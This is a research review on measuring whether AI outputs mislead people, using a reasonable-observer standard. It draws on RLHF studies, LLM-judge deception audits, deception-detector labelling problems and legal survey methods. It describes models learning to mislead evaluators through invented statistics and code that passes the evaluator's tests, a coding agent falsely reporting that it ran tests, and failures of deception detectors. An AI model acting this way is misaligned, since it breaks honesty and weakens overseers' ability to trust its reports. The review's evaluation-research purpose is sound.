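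In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) measured several of these effects separately. In September 2023, they showed 365 US adults a seven-minute lesson about viruses, either as originally recorded or with a synthetic face, a synthetic voice or both. Faults in the synthetic versions lowered the message's credibility but had little effect on how much viewers learned. An evaluator who asked only about the video's origin would have missed the result about learning. The generators are now old, and newer ones might not lower credibility at all. The credibility score also averaged ratings for "accurate", "authentic" and "believable", so it mixed judgments of content with judgments of origin.

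Content judgements also have drawbacks. Someone must establish the facts, and the panel's answers will depend on what its members already knew and wanted to believe. If 80% of people accept a false story about a politician they dislike, the story may explain more of that result than the generator does. To measure the generator's effect, the evaluator needs another group that receives the same claim in plain text. Many fakes also make no clear claim. A portrait of a nonexistent person is neither true nor false until someone uses it, for example in a dating profile, so the evaluator has to test the profile as well as the face.

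## Tests of misleading answers and conversations

People who ask a chatbot about a drug or a tax rule usually know that a machine wrote the reply, but they can still form a false belief from it. Evaluations of language models therefore mostly need content judgements. A researcher collects questions with known answers, obtains both correct and incorrect replies, and asks people which ones they accept.

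### Training on human approval

An early demonstration, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), tested whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes a language model's wrong answers harder to catch. In this standard training method, people rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the first model to earn high predicted ratings. If people approve of wrong answers that sound right, the training rewards those answers too.

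In the reading task, a small model answered questions about long passages by choosing one of two answers and arguing for it. The researchers hired 35 experienced readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, who saw the passage and the argument and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students who knew Python well had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. The researchers did not tell them whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF, and paid them more for correct judgements.

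| Task and source of the reward | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF | Judgements in error, before and after | Change in approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 41.0%, 65.1% | 42.9%, 58.5% | +6.0 points |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 46.7%, 70.2% | 40.8%, 48.2% | +9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6%, 47.9% | 31.3%, 45.7% | +14.3 points |

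RLHF barely changed how often the outputs were correct, so the extra approval was mostly undeserved. The acceptance rates for wrong outputs cover only questions both versions of the model got wrong, which makes the comparison fair.

These figures also help test whether the evaluators simply became more trusting. If half the answers are right both before and after training, as is roughly true of the reading task, the change in how often people accept right answers equals the change in approval minus the change in errors. That is a rise of only 2 points with the general reward (9.4 − 7.4) and a fall of almost 10 with the other reward (6.0 − 15.6). More trusting evaluators would have accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Their sensitivity must therefore have fallen, because the arguments for wrong answers had become harder to tell from the arguments for right ones.

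The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Before RLHF, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. Wrong programs became harder to read, so the students had to rely on their own tests, which the programs often passed. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests.

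The time limit affects how these results apply to a reasonable observer. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), which most people would take about 15 minutes to read. Someone who asks a chatbot about a long report because they have no time to read it is in a similar position, but ordinary care would require a lawyer checking a court filing to spend longer.

### Problems with the training

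The human results are better supported than the explanation for them. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the training process had cut the passages to under 500 tokens. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was not given the passage at all. With so little information, the trained model could do little to become more accurate, but it could still learn to sound more convincing.

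Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for one of the three settings, the reading task with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, used a newer model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%; in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%. When they removed the text again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. These results don't support their conclusion that the missing text entirely explains the original pattern, because the newer model or the added reasoning may also have helped to eliminate it.

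Wen and colleagues did not mention the limited information in their paper, but they defended it as realistic because people evaluating answers often cannot check everything. The study is therefore weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead. However, Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people, and their criticism does not change what those tests measured. The evaluators still accepted many more wrong answers from the trained models, and a reasonable-observer test would count those answers as misleading regardless of what went wrong in training.

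### Explanations and sources

A chatbot's answer usually comes with an explanation, which may help people assess the answer or simply persuade them to accept it. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from the model DeepSeek R1. Each participant judged four right and four wrong answers and earned a bonus for correct judgements. About 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

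The table converts the results into sensitivity (d') and criterion (c). Here c measures how reluctant people were to call an answer wrong.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | 0.22 |
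| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | 0.19 |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support two of their conclusions. They conclude that only the two-sided explanation improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but the full reasoning improved it about as much. They also conclude that the one-sided explanations increased "false trust", which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But that share was 47.3% with no explanation and lower with every kind of explanation, ranging from 40.9% to 43.9%.

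The one-sided argument raised acceptance of wrong answers by less than four points. This is well within the margin of error, which is around 14 points with about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group. But both the full reasoning and the one-sided argument made people noticeably more willing to accept answers in general. The two-sided explanation is still promising because it improved sensitivity without this side effect, but it needs a larger test.

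*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) supports the concern about persuasion more directly. Explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves. If an evaluator removes the explanation or links before showing an answer to a panel, the share of the panel that is misled may therefore differ from the share of real users who are.

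### Questioning a model and changing a mind

In a conversation, people can ask follow-up questions, which might help them notice deception. *RogueAI* (2026) tested this with a game in which a player questions two AI agents and tries to identify the deceptive one. In a three-day public trial in Italy, players were right in 56.6% of 415 sessions, with a margin of error of about five points. This is better than the 50% expected from guessing, but only slightly, with a d' of about 0.2. The deceptive agent gave shorter, more hedged and less helpful answers, but players did not use this clue.

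Players in the game knew that one agent was deceptive, so they were judging intent, which few chatbot users would think to do. They could also identify the deceptive agent and still believe something false it had told them earlier, or pick the wrong agent without having believed either one.

Studies of manipulation come closer to measuring belief. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates how often a model uses manipulative methods from how far it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. Participants reported their views on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the model tried to influence them. Those who began on the side opposite the model's goal counted as having flipped if they crossed the midpoint, so someone who moved from 49 to 51 would have flipped, but someone who moved from 5 to 45 would not. The measure also tracks movement towards the position the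 model was promoting, which may or may not be true. To calculate a misled share from such data, an evaluator would need to know which position was false and decide how strongly a person must hold it to count as misled.

Other studies ask people to rate conversations they didn't take part in. Abdulhai and colleagues had annotators rate 60 dialogues, 15 for each of four tasks, on a five-point scale of deceptiveness, and found that their belief measure matched these ratings best. With only 15 dialogues, an observed correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.85. The ratings also measure how deceptive the dialogues seemed to the annotators, who could recognise a dialogue as deceptive without being deceived by it.

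### What users remember noticing

Researchers can also ask chatbot users about their own experience. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied what they call banal deception, in which a system misleads people through its context and their habits of mind, without intending to. They surveyed 220 ChatGPT users in Britain and the United States and interviewed 12 of them in early 2024.

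In the survey, 53.6% said they had received oversimplified answers, 47.3% outdated information, 39.5% factual errors and 16.4% fabricated stories. (The paper's introduction gives 42.27% for outdated information, but its chart shows 104 of 220 people, which is 47.3%.) Only 8.6% said they always checked ChatGPT's answers. After a deceptive answer, 54.1% kept using ChatGPT, 38.6% used it less and 7.3% stopped.

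The interviews better explain why people miss errors. Most participants found partly correct answers especially hard to judge. A marketing manager asked for leading figures in her industry and received a list of both real and invented people. A solicitor said he felt "incompetent" when answers fell outside his expertise and would take them as true. Even so, nine of the 12 participants said that ChatGPT does not deceive intentionally, and one called its errors incompetence.

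These self-reports can't show how often ChatGPT misleads people. Zhan and colleagues recruited only people who said they had already received deceptive answers, so the percentages don't describe ChatGPT users in general. People can also report only the errors they noticed. If two chatbots each gave a user ten wrong answers, and the user noticed five from the first and none from the second, a survey would make the second look better, although it misled the user twice as often. Fabricated stories may rank last in the survey because they are rare or because they are convincing. No one checked whether the answers that participants remembered as deceptive were actually wrong.

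### An audit by language models

Human panels are slow and expensive, so many evaluations of conversations use judge models instead. The *ASSERT* audit by Fogliato and colleagues at Microsoft shows unusually clearly how such an evaluation works, because they changed one part at a time and recorded how each change affected the result.

They define deception as a material misrepresentation of supplied facts, whatever the system's intent. Claiming more certainty or evidence than those facts support also counts, as do unsupported claims about the system's own actions. The judge may not use its own knowledge of the world to decide what is true. Clearly marked fiction and role-play do not count.

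A language model then drafted a scoring rubric, which the researchers edited into ten criteria. Six describe behaviour that should not occur:

- making a materially false assertion
- leaving out something in a way that misleads
- inventing or misattributing evidence
- misdescribing the system's own actions or abilities
- agreeing with the user without justification
- giving way to pressure over several turns

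The other four require good behaviour when the conversation calls for it, such as admitting uncertainty, attributing sources faithfully, describing the system's own actions accurately and resisting pressure.

The team combined the six kinds of bad behaviour with four situations, in which the user relies on the answer, states something false, challenges a contradiction or asks for an official account. Each combination had five scenarios, for a total of 120. Grok 4.3 wrote the scenarios and played the user for up to six turns with GPT-5.5, the system under test. Another instance of GPT-5.5 judged each conversation, first deciding which criteria applied and then whether the system had met them. A conversation failed if the system broke any applicable criterion, even if it later corrected its mistake. In this baseline version, 82% of conversations passed.

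Because a conversation fails if it violates any one criterion, the result is sensitive to small errors by the judge. If a judge wrongly found a violation 2% of the time on each of ten criteria, independently, it would fail 18% of honest conversations (1 − 0.98^10), the same as the failure rate in the baseline audit. Not all ten criteria apply to every conversation and the errors may not be independent, so this match does not show that the audit's failures were false alarms. But the rule does mean that an evaluator could lower the pass rate just by dividing the same rubric into more criteria.

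### The same conversations with different judges

Fogliato and colleagues gave the same 120 conversations with GPT-5.5 to two other judge models. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 80% of them and Grok 4.3 passed 95%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 passed almost the same share but often failed different conversations. At least one of them failed 36 conversations, but both failed only ten. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was about 0.3.

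The team then tested all three models as systems and as judges.

| Judge model | Pass rate for GPT-5.5 | Pass rate for Opus 4.7 | Pass rate for Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each rank first when acting as the judge. This looks like favouritism, and other researchers have found that language models can prefer their own outputs, but different standards could produce the same pattern. As judges, GPT-5.5 failed 125 of the 360 conversations, Opus 4.7 failed 68 and Grok 4.3 failed 11. When GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both failed a conversation, they usually cited similar criteria. They mainly disagreed about which conversations were bad enough to fail.

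The judges still disagreed when they gave one overall verdict on each conversation instead of scoring ten criteria. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each passed 84% of the 120 conversations, but they gave different verdicts on 20 of them. Grok 4.3 passed 99%.

Other choices also changed the pass rate. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, the rate was about 80% when the instructions were to fail a conversation on any plausible evidence, and above 90% when they required direct and unambiguous evidence. Replacing Grok 4.3 with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user also raised the rate above 90%, perhaps because GPT-5.5 gave the system fewer opportunities to fail. Pass rates also varied by situation, from 77% when the user stated something false to 87% when the user asked for an official account.

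Repeated runs of the same audit were much more stable. When GPT-5.5 judged the baseline conversations five more times, the pass rate stayed between 81% and 83%. Three new sets of conversations from the same scenarios gave rates from 82% to 87%. This stability is evidence that the differences between judges are not random noise. A developer who keeps the written specification fixed can therefore use the audit to check whether an update has made a system much worse.

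Stability doesn't show which judge is right, however, because a judge that always overlooks the same kind of omission will give very stable results. *ASSERT* compares judge models with one another, not with people's reactions, so it cannot show whether the 125 failures or the 11 are closer to the number of conversations that would mislead users. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a difference between systems as decisive if a reasonable change to the audit could produce a difference of the same size. By that standard, the audit does not establish which of the three systems is the least deceptive.

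### Testing whether an error matters

Materiality requires judges to decide whether an error would matter to the user, as well as whether the statement matches the supplied facts. They can mostly compare the statement with the facts by reading the text, but they have to predict what would matter to a person. Two judges could agree that an answer left out a condition but disagree about whether anyone would have acted on it.

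An evaluator can test this prediction by giving one group of people the original answer and another group a corrected version, then asking both to make the same decision. If a chatbot says a plan is approved but doesn't mention a required safety review, the evaluator might ask people whether they would start work today. If 70% of the first group would start and 30% of the second, the omission was material. If the figures were 70% and 68%, it probably wasn't material to that decision, even though the answer was inaccurate.

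Tests with human participants are too expensive to run on every answer. Reliably detecting a 10-percentage-point difference takes about 390 people in each group when roughly half of them would choose each option. An evaluator could use a judge model to screen thousands of conversations, then run human tests on a sample. The sample would need to include conversations the judge passed, because checking only the failures would not reveal the material errors the judge missed.

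### Do judge models believe too readily?

People tend to assume that what they hear is true, and judge models may have learned this truth bias from human writing. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (2026) describes research that measures the bias in judge models the same way as in people. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research by Markowitz and Hancock, which found that language models inherit and even amplify the bias. In the paper's own experiment, a language model rewrote people's lies to sound truthful, and an automated detector accepted 90.6% of the rewritten lies. The model fooled the detector more often than human rewriters did.

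*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) examined the reasons a Mistral model gave for its errors. The model often accepted statements because they were factually plausible, though its task was to judge whether the speaker was sincere. It also tended to treat expressions of personal belief as evidence of honesty. The size of the bias depended more on the collection of statements than on the language they were in.

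These studies tested models on statements by people, usually without facts to check them against. A judge in the Microsoft audit receives the relevant facts, so it has less need to rely on plausibility. As a judge, Grok 4.3 failed 11 of 360 conversations, which is consistent with truth bias but could also reflect sensible leniency toward minor errors. Judge models are also not trusting in every task. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged portraits, it called most of the real photographs AI-generated.

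A judge that believes plausible falsehoods could be useful for predicting what an ordinary user would believe, but it would be a poor judge of accuracy. An evaluator who wants to assess both should ask about each separately, because a single verdict of "not deceptive" could mean that the answer was true or that the judge was fooled.

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias by including conversations whose status is already known, ideally from human tests. Suppose the judge fails a share H of the misleading conversations and a share F of the others. If the true share of misleading conversations is p, the judge will fail

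f = pH + (1 − p)F

of them, and solving for p gives

p = (f − F) / (H − F)

Suppose a judge fails 18% of conversations. If H is 70% and F is 10%, the corrected share is about 13%. If H is 50% and F is 5%, it is about 29%. The same raw result can therefore overstate or understate the problem, depending on the judge. The correction works only if the known conversations resemble the new ones, and it becomes very uncertain when H and F are close together. It also corrects only the total and doesn't identify which verdicts were wrong.

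### The labelling problem

To test a deception detector, researchers need examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that researchers lack such examples for strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve something. They are mainly concerned with future systems that might hide their aims from their developers.

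A false or misleading signal can have a much simpler cause than strategy. A stick insect fools predators with its shape, and a dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before, without any idea of what its owner believes. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may also be giving a learned response. To show that a model is acting strategically, a researcher would have to change what the other party knows and see whether the model changes its behaviour in response.

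Role-play also makes dishonesty harder to judge. MASK, a benchmark of honesty in language models, gives a model facts and then pressures it to contradict them. In one scenario, the model is a secret agent guarding classified documents after a security incident that nobody else knows about, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with a scene in which the agent snaps to attention and gives the President his word that everything is secure. MASK would label this dishonest because it contradicts the supplied facts. But Gemini wrote stage directions, which suggests that it treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

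Smith and colleagues tested this interpretation by asking several Google models whether they would expect to receive such prompts from real users. Most of the models rated most types of MASK prompt as much less plausible than real prompts from working applications. When the researchers asked Gemini who had probably written the MASK prompts, it often answered that an AI safety researcher had. The question itself may have made the models suspicious, so their answers do not prove that they had recognised the fiction earlier. MASK's designers intended it mainly to measure a model's overall tendency to lie, and a doubtful label on one answer matters less for that purpose than for training a detector.

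A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. When researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it maintained this identity under most questioning. The researchers interpret this as a change in belief. If they are right, Gemini's false answers about itself were sincere.

Some researchers avoid the question of strategy by looking for statements that a model knows to be false, but they still have to decide what the model believes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines the model's belief as whatever its ordinary assistant persona says consistently across five attempts, and excludes questions that the assistant gets wrong. Any role-played answer that contradicts this belief counts as a lie. This rule makes the labels consistent, but it settles by definition whether such answers are lies. A model playing a flat-earther at a user's request is lying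 under this rule, even if the user knows exactly what to expect.

### Would a user in this position be misled?

A reasonable-observer question removes much of this difficulty because nobody has to establish what the model believes. The person who wrote the secret-agent scenario knows about the incident, so Gemini's answer would not mislead them. If a company gave a customer-service chatbot hidden instructions to deny a data breach, the same kind of reply would mislead a customer who asked whether their data was safe. The evaluator can label the two cases differently without deciding whether either model was playing a role.

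The question also helps in judging an example in which a user asked about modifying a virus, said that the right answer would help them make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter. Gemma 3 gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the plan. A grader who scored only the letter would label the reply deceptive, but nobody who read the whole reply would be deceived. The model that believes it is Qwen could seriously mislead a user who asks which company will receive their data, even if its answer is sincere.

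People's reactions to a model's output can also reveal problems that a detector of bad intent misses. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method based on a model's internal activity. The method had earlier identified faulty programs almost perfectly when they came from a model with deliberately planted flaws. It did little better than guessing on programs from their own RLHF-trained model, even though people often accepted that model's faulty programs.

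Asking whether a reasonable observer would be misled doesn't replace a test for strategic deception. A model that tries to hide sabotage from its developers and fails has misled nobody, yet the attempt is an important warning. This standard would also give the same result for an honest mistake and an equally convincing lie, although the developers might need to fix them in different ways.

The evaluator still has to define the user's position and establish the facts. The facts are easy to establish for a multiple-choice exam but much harder for advice about a new medical treatment. If a judge model decides whether a reasonable observer would be misled, its verdict is a prediction of how people would respond and needs checking against a human panel.

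The reasonable-observer standard cannot correct for an unrealistic test. If a model treats a prompt as fiction, its reply may be a poor guide to what it would tell a real President or a real customer. Even if a panel correctly judged that the reply would mislead someone who took it seriously, the evaluator would still not know how often the model gives such replies outside the test.

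## Turning reasonable into a pass mark

A panel produces a percentage, but a developer deciding whether to release a chatbot, or a regulator deciding whether to stop one, needs a yes or a no. The argument for using the reasonable-observer standard to get there has four premises:

1. Outsiders can't reliably observe what an AI system intends, so evaluations need a test based on the audience.
2. Almost every output misleads somebody, so the test needs a threshold.
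3. The law has long used the reasonable observer to set such a threshold.
4. Panels can measure how a reasonable observer would react.

Each premise faces a serious objection, and the replies affect how an evaluator should design the test.

### Failed lies

People interpret one another's motives using inborn social abilities, introspection and a shared understanding built up over thousands of years. Tarsney points out that we have none of these advantages with AI systems. We can't always rely on the intentions of the people behind a system instead. For example, a political campaign might have a model write and send personal text messages, some of them false, without any staff knowing what they said.

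But a test that measures only whether the audience was misled gives full marks to an AI that lies unconvincingly. If a coding agent falsely reports that it ran a program's tests, and everyone on the panel checks the log and disbelieves the report, the share of panelists misled is zero.

The best reply is to test for dishonesty separately instead of expecting one number to cover both dishonesty and the share of people misled. A failed lie is also a reason to distrust a low misled share. Tarsney notes that a system that intends to deceive may succeed in a wider range of circumstances than one that doesn't, and a panel covers only some of them. After a failed lie, the evaluator should repeat the test with users who have no log to check. The difficulty of observing intent is therefore a reason to add an audience test while keeping tests of intent.

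### Vulnerable people below the threshold

Any threshold above zero tolerates some deception, and the same people may be deceived every time. If a rule allows an answer to mislead up to 15% of a panel, a chatbot passes when each of its answers misleads 8%. But that 8% might be mostly the same people each time, such as those who read English poorly.

An evaluator can apply the threshold separately to each group the system will foreseeably reach, much as the law does with advertisements aimed at children or the sick. This works for a few groups, but with ten groups and an independent 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless answer for each, the answer would fail for at least one group about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10). The evaluator therefore has to choose a small number of groups beforehand.

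Personalisation makes it harder to choose which groups of users to consider. In Bloomberg Law's *AI, E-Commerce Test Limits of the Reasonable Consumer Standard* (2026), the law professor Lauren Willis warns that companies can now divide up consumers and end up "deceiving all these little groups in slightly different ways". A chatbot's answer may reach only one person, so the evaluator has to sample many answers to similar users and apply the threshold to the system as a whole. Rory Van Loo, another law professor, expects shoppers to be especially vulnerable to AI agents that they regard as helpers. When an evaluator chooses the groups, users' trust in the system may therefore matter as much as their age.

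### Judges who overrule the count

Courts have used the reasonable-observer standard long enough to show that judges can apply it to unfamiliar products, but judges don't simply count how many people were misled. Many of the relevant cases arise under the Lanham Act, an American statute that lets companies sue competitors for false advertising and trademark infringement. According to *The Use of Surveys in Lanham Act Cases* (2023), a guide by the consultancy Brattle, courts generally don't treat a survey as decisive when it shows that consumers misunderstood a literally true advertisement.

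In *Pernod Ricard v. Bacardi* (2011), the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, went further. Bacardi made a rum called Havana Club in Puerto Rico and said so on the label. The court held that the label as a whole could not mislead a reasonable consumer about where the rum came from, whatever a survey found. *Havana Club Defense Against Surveys* (2012), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, says that only one earlier appeals decision had supported this defence, and other courts had not followed it. *Third Circuit Indicates Judicial Disenchantment with Consumer Survey Evidence*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, interprets the ruling as a sign of wider impatience with surveys.

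A fixed percentage can still reflect the judges' standard, even though judges can overrule the count, because an evaluator can make the same value judgement earlier. A court considers one label after a dispute has begun. An evaluator with thousands of answers to test can decide in writing, before testing starts, which misreadings are unreasonable and what share of misled users is too high. The panel then supplies the facts. Deciding in advance loses some of a court's flexibility, so the evaluator might allow exceptions as long as someone publishes the reasons for them. The value judgement also remains open to challenge, since the standard's centuries of use don't show that 15% is the right amount of deception to tolerate.

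### Panels that know they are panels

People who know they are in a study may read more carefully than they would at home, or look for a trick. Lawyers have dealt with a related problem for decades. Diamond and Franklyn describe how parties in early trademark cases called hand-picked consumers as witnesses. Surveys later replaced these witnesses with a planned sample of people who all answer the same questions without knowing who sponsored the survey. In *Novartis Consumer Health, Inc. v. Johnson & Johnson-Merck Consumer Pharmaceuticals Co* (2002), a Third Circuit ruling about a heartburn medicine, the survey was "double blind", meaning neither the participants nor the interviewers knew its purpose.

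Blinding hides the purpose of a study, but participants still know they are in one. A control group, which sees a harmless version of the same material, removes only the effects of being studied that are equal in both groups. The trial judge in the heartburn case thought the control group had eliminated any bias from leading questions. The Third Circuit declined to adopt this view, because such questions might have affected the test group more.

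Alertness can cause the same problem. A careful reader may notice that a misleading answer has left something out, but the corrected version has no such omission. Alertness then lowers the number of misled people only in the test group, which makes the difference between the groups too small. An evaluator can reduce this effect by giving people a task, such as planning a journey with the chatbot's help, and asking about the false belief only afterwards. If participants knew they were checking answers, a low share of misled people is weak evidence that the system is safe, but a high share is still worrying because the answers misled even people who were on their guard.

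### Average, ideal or a mixture

An evaluator also has to decide what "reasonable" means. *How People Judge What Is Reasonable* (Tobia, 2018) distinguishes between statistical theories, which equate the reasonable with the average, prescriptive theories, which equate it with an ideal, and hybrid theories, which combine the two. An evaluator using a statistical theory would judge an ambiguous chatbot answer by how the average user interprets it, even if that user is careless, while one using a prescriptive theory would judge it by how users ought to interpret it, even if hardly anyone does.

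Tobia argues that neither extreme fits the law. A prejudice isn't reasonable just because it is widespread. But most courts judging advertisements consider whether people are typically misled, and some require a survey or similar evidence.

To find out how ordinary people use the word "reasonable", Tobia asked people to estimate reasonable amounts and compared their answers with other people's estimates of the average and ideal amounts. These are some of the mean answers.

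| Quantity | Average | Reasonable | Ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of television a day | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Servings of vegetables a month | 34 | 46 | 68 |
| Hours of notice before a landlord enters | 28 | 32 | 35 |
| Extra costs on a $10,000 building project | $2,500 | $1,700 | $1,300 |

In the first experiment, 48 people recruited online judged 20 everyday quantities. The reasonable amount fell between the average and the ideal for 17 of them. By chance, it would fall there about a third of the time. The same was true for 18 of the 20 when another 59 people imagined they were on a jury. A third experiment, with 217 people, used 13 quantities closer to real legal disputes, and the reasonable amount fell in between for 11 of them, with or without the jury setting. But without that setting, the evidence favoured a mixture of the average and the ideal over the ideal alone by only about two to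 one.

Tobia (2025), in *The Nature of Reasonableness*, reports a similar test with 2,351 people in ten countries and 33 questions. In nine of the countries, the median reasonable amount was between the average and the ideal, or equal to one of them, for at least 85% of the questions. In India, this was true for only 30% of the questions, no better than chance. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too. For example, the figure given for the ideal share of pupils who suffer bullying was higher than the figure for the average share. Recruitment also differed between countries, from paid panels to word of mouth.

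These experiments show a group's average answer, but not how each person reached theirs. If half the participants took "reasonable" to mean average and the other half took it to mean ideal, the group's mean would also fall between the two. Baumgartner and Kneer instead classified uses of "reasonable" in a large collection of text and found that only about 17% were purely descriptive. They see this as support for prescriptive theories and a challenge to hybrid ones. Both findings could be right, since a word can express approval even when the amount people approve of depends partly on what is common.

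An evaluator could use Tobia's method to decide how much care to expect from users. Suppose people say the average person spends one minute checking a chatbot's answer about a drug dose, that ten minutes would be ideal, and that four would be reasonable. The evaluator could give each judge four minutes and the sources a real user would have. The evaluator would still have to decide what share of judges ending up with a false belief is acceptable. Tobia's 2025 article similarly leaves open how far conduct has to depart from the reasonable amount before people call it unreasonable.

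A second panel could judge whether the misled people had made a reasonable mistake, but its members should not learn what happened next. In *Reconstructing Reasonableness with Social Science*, Tobia (2026) describes an experiment in which 24% of mock jurors who learned that a therapist's patient had become violent called the therapist negligent, compared with 6% of those who learned that no violence had occurred. Tobia suggests that researchers should also ask what remains of the concept of reasonableness once they have removed such biases.

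### What users would endorse on reflection

Tarsney defines deception by AI systems in terms of what people would believe under "semi-ideal" conditions, with full public information and enough time to think. Tarsney intends this idealised standard to be stricter than the one people must meet. We tolerate a car manufacturer advertising a safety award without mentioning a competitor's award from a more credible organisation. Buyers expect such selectiveness, and sellers are not vastly better at persuasion than buyers are at resisting it. But AI systems can tailor such messages to millions of people at once, and they may become far more persuasive than any salesperson.

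The conditions are only semi-ideal, so people in them don't need to know everything or reason perfectly, and an evaluator could create them. The law expects ordinary care from the person who reads the answer, whereas Tarsney expects none and uses that person's better-informed view only as a benchmark. A clear answer that tends to produce a careless misreading is therefore deceptive on this definition, however foolish the misreading.

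In a panel test, the control group would receive a set of sources and an afternoon to read them, rather than a corrected answer, so the evaluator would not have to decide what is true. But if some people still rejected a well-established fact after reading everything, an accurate answer that moved them towards the fact would count as deceptive. This drawback comes from not letting developers or regulators decide what people ought to believe. The threshold must also come from outside the definition, which specifies only that a deceptive statement "tends" to move beliefs the wrong way.

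These tests are too expensive to run on every model, so Tarsney proposes using the results of sustained human inquiry to train a separate AI system, perhaps once for each generation of models. That system would flag misleading answers and add the missing context. Until such a system exists, evaluators could reserve the semi-ideal test for a few contested questions and use corrected answers as the control for the rest.

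### Simulated panels

In *The Generative Reasonable Person*, Arbel (2025) tested a cheaper substitute for human panels by repeating three published studies of lay judgement with language models. The models, which included GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, made nearly 10,000 decisions. Each decision came from a new session with no memory of the others, so Arbel could assign sessions to different conditions at random, like participants in a trial. In many sessions the model played a person with a given age, income and political outlook.

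Jaeger (2021), one of the human studies, found that people judge negligence mainly by what others do. Participants rated failing to take a precaution about 5 points worse on a 21-point scale when 90% of people took it than when 10% did. Whether the precaution was worth its cost made a difference of only 1.1 points, which could be due to chance. The models also gave more weight to common practice than to cost, but both effects were larger, at 9.7 and 4.4 points. If people judge fact-checking the same way, they will excuse a user who trusts a chatbot as long as most other users do.

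In another study, a shop assistant lies to a customer who is buying a product only for the reward points. People thought a lie about the points would matter more to the customer than a lie about what the product was, yet they also thought the customer had consented more fully when the lie was about the points. Seven of the eight models reproduced each half of this pattern. But when the lie was about the points, people rated consent at 4.7 out of 7 on average, while the models rated it at 2.4. With a pass mark at the midpoint of 4, people's average rating would have counted as consent and the models' would not.

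The last study concerned a fee hidden in a contract's fine print. People thought that a court would probably enforce the fee, were less sure that the customer had consented to it, and rated its fairness lowest. All eight models' ratings fell in the same order. Five models' ratings were closer to those of ordinary people than to those of people with legal training, which could easily be chance.

Arbel concludes that models are better at showing what tends to matter to people than how much it matters, and should assist human decision-makers without replacing them. The share of users misled is a magnitude, so the results don't justify using simulated participants to decide whether 14% or 22% of users hold a false belief. An evaluator could still reasonably use them to compare drafts of a survey question, or to choose which of two disclaimers to test on people.

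Models' answers also tend towards majority views, which makes them least reliable for the vulnerable groups that an average already neglects. Some of their agreement with people could come from memorisation, since all three studies were already in print, and Arbel does not rule this out. Participants in the studies knew the facts and judged someone else's conduct, consent or contract, so none of the studies tested whether participants themselves were misled. To simulate a misled user, a model that can identify an answer as false has to respond as if it couldn't, and judge models already differ in which conversations they label deceptive.

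### How surveys reach a number

The heartburn case shows how American courts turn people's reactions into a percentage. Novartis, which made the antacid Maalox, objected when its rival Johnson & Johnson-Merck introduced "Mylanta Night Time Strength". A survey expert split 432 people into two groups, showing the new product to the test group and Mylanta Extra Strength to the control group. About 30% of the test group thought the medicine gave relief all night, compared with fewer than 5% of the control group. Lawyers call the control figure "noise" because it estimates how many people would have held the belief whatever the disputed label said. Subtracting it left 25%, which the trial judge accepted as a substantial part of the audience.

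A good control changes only the disputed feature. The National Law Review describes a survey about a website called thevoiceofamerica.com, whose name resembled that of the US broadcaster Voice of America. The test group saw the website as it was, and the control group saw a version with a different name.

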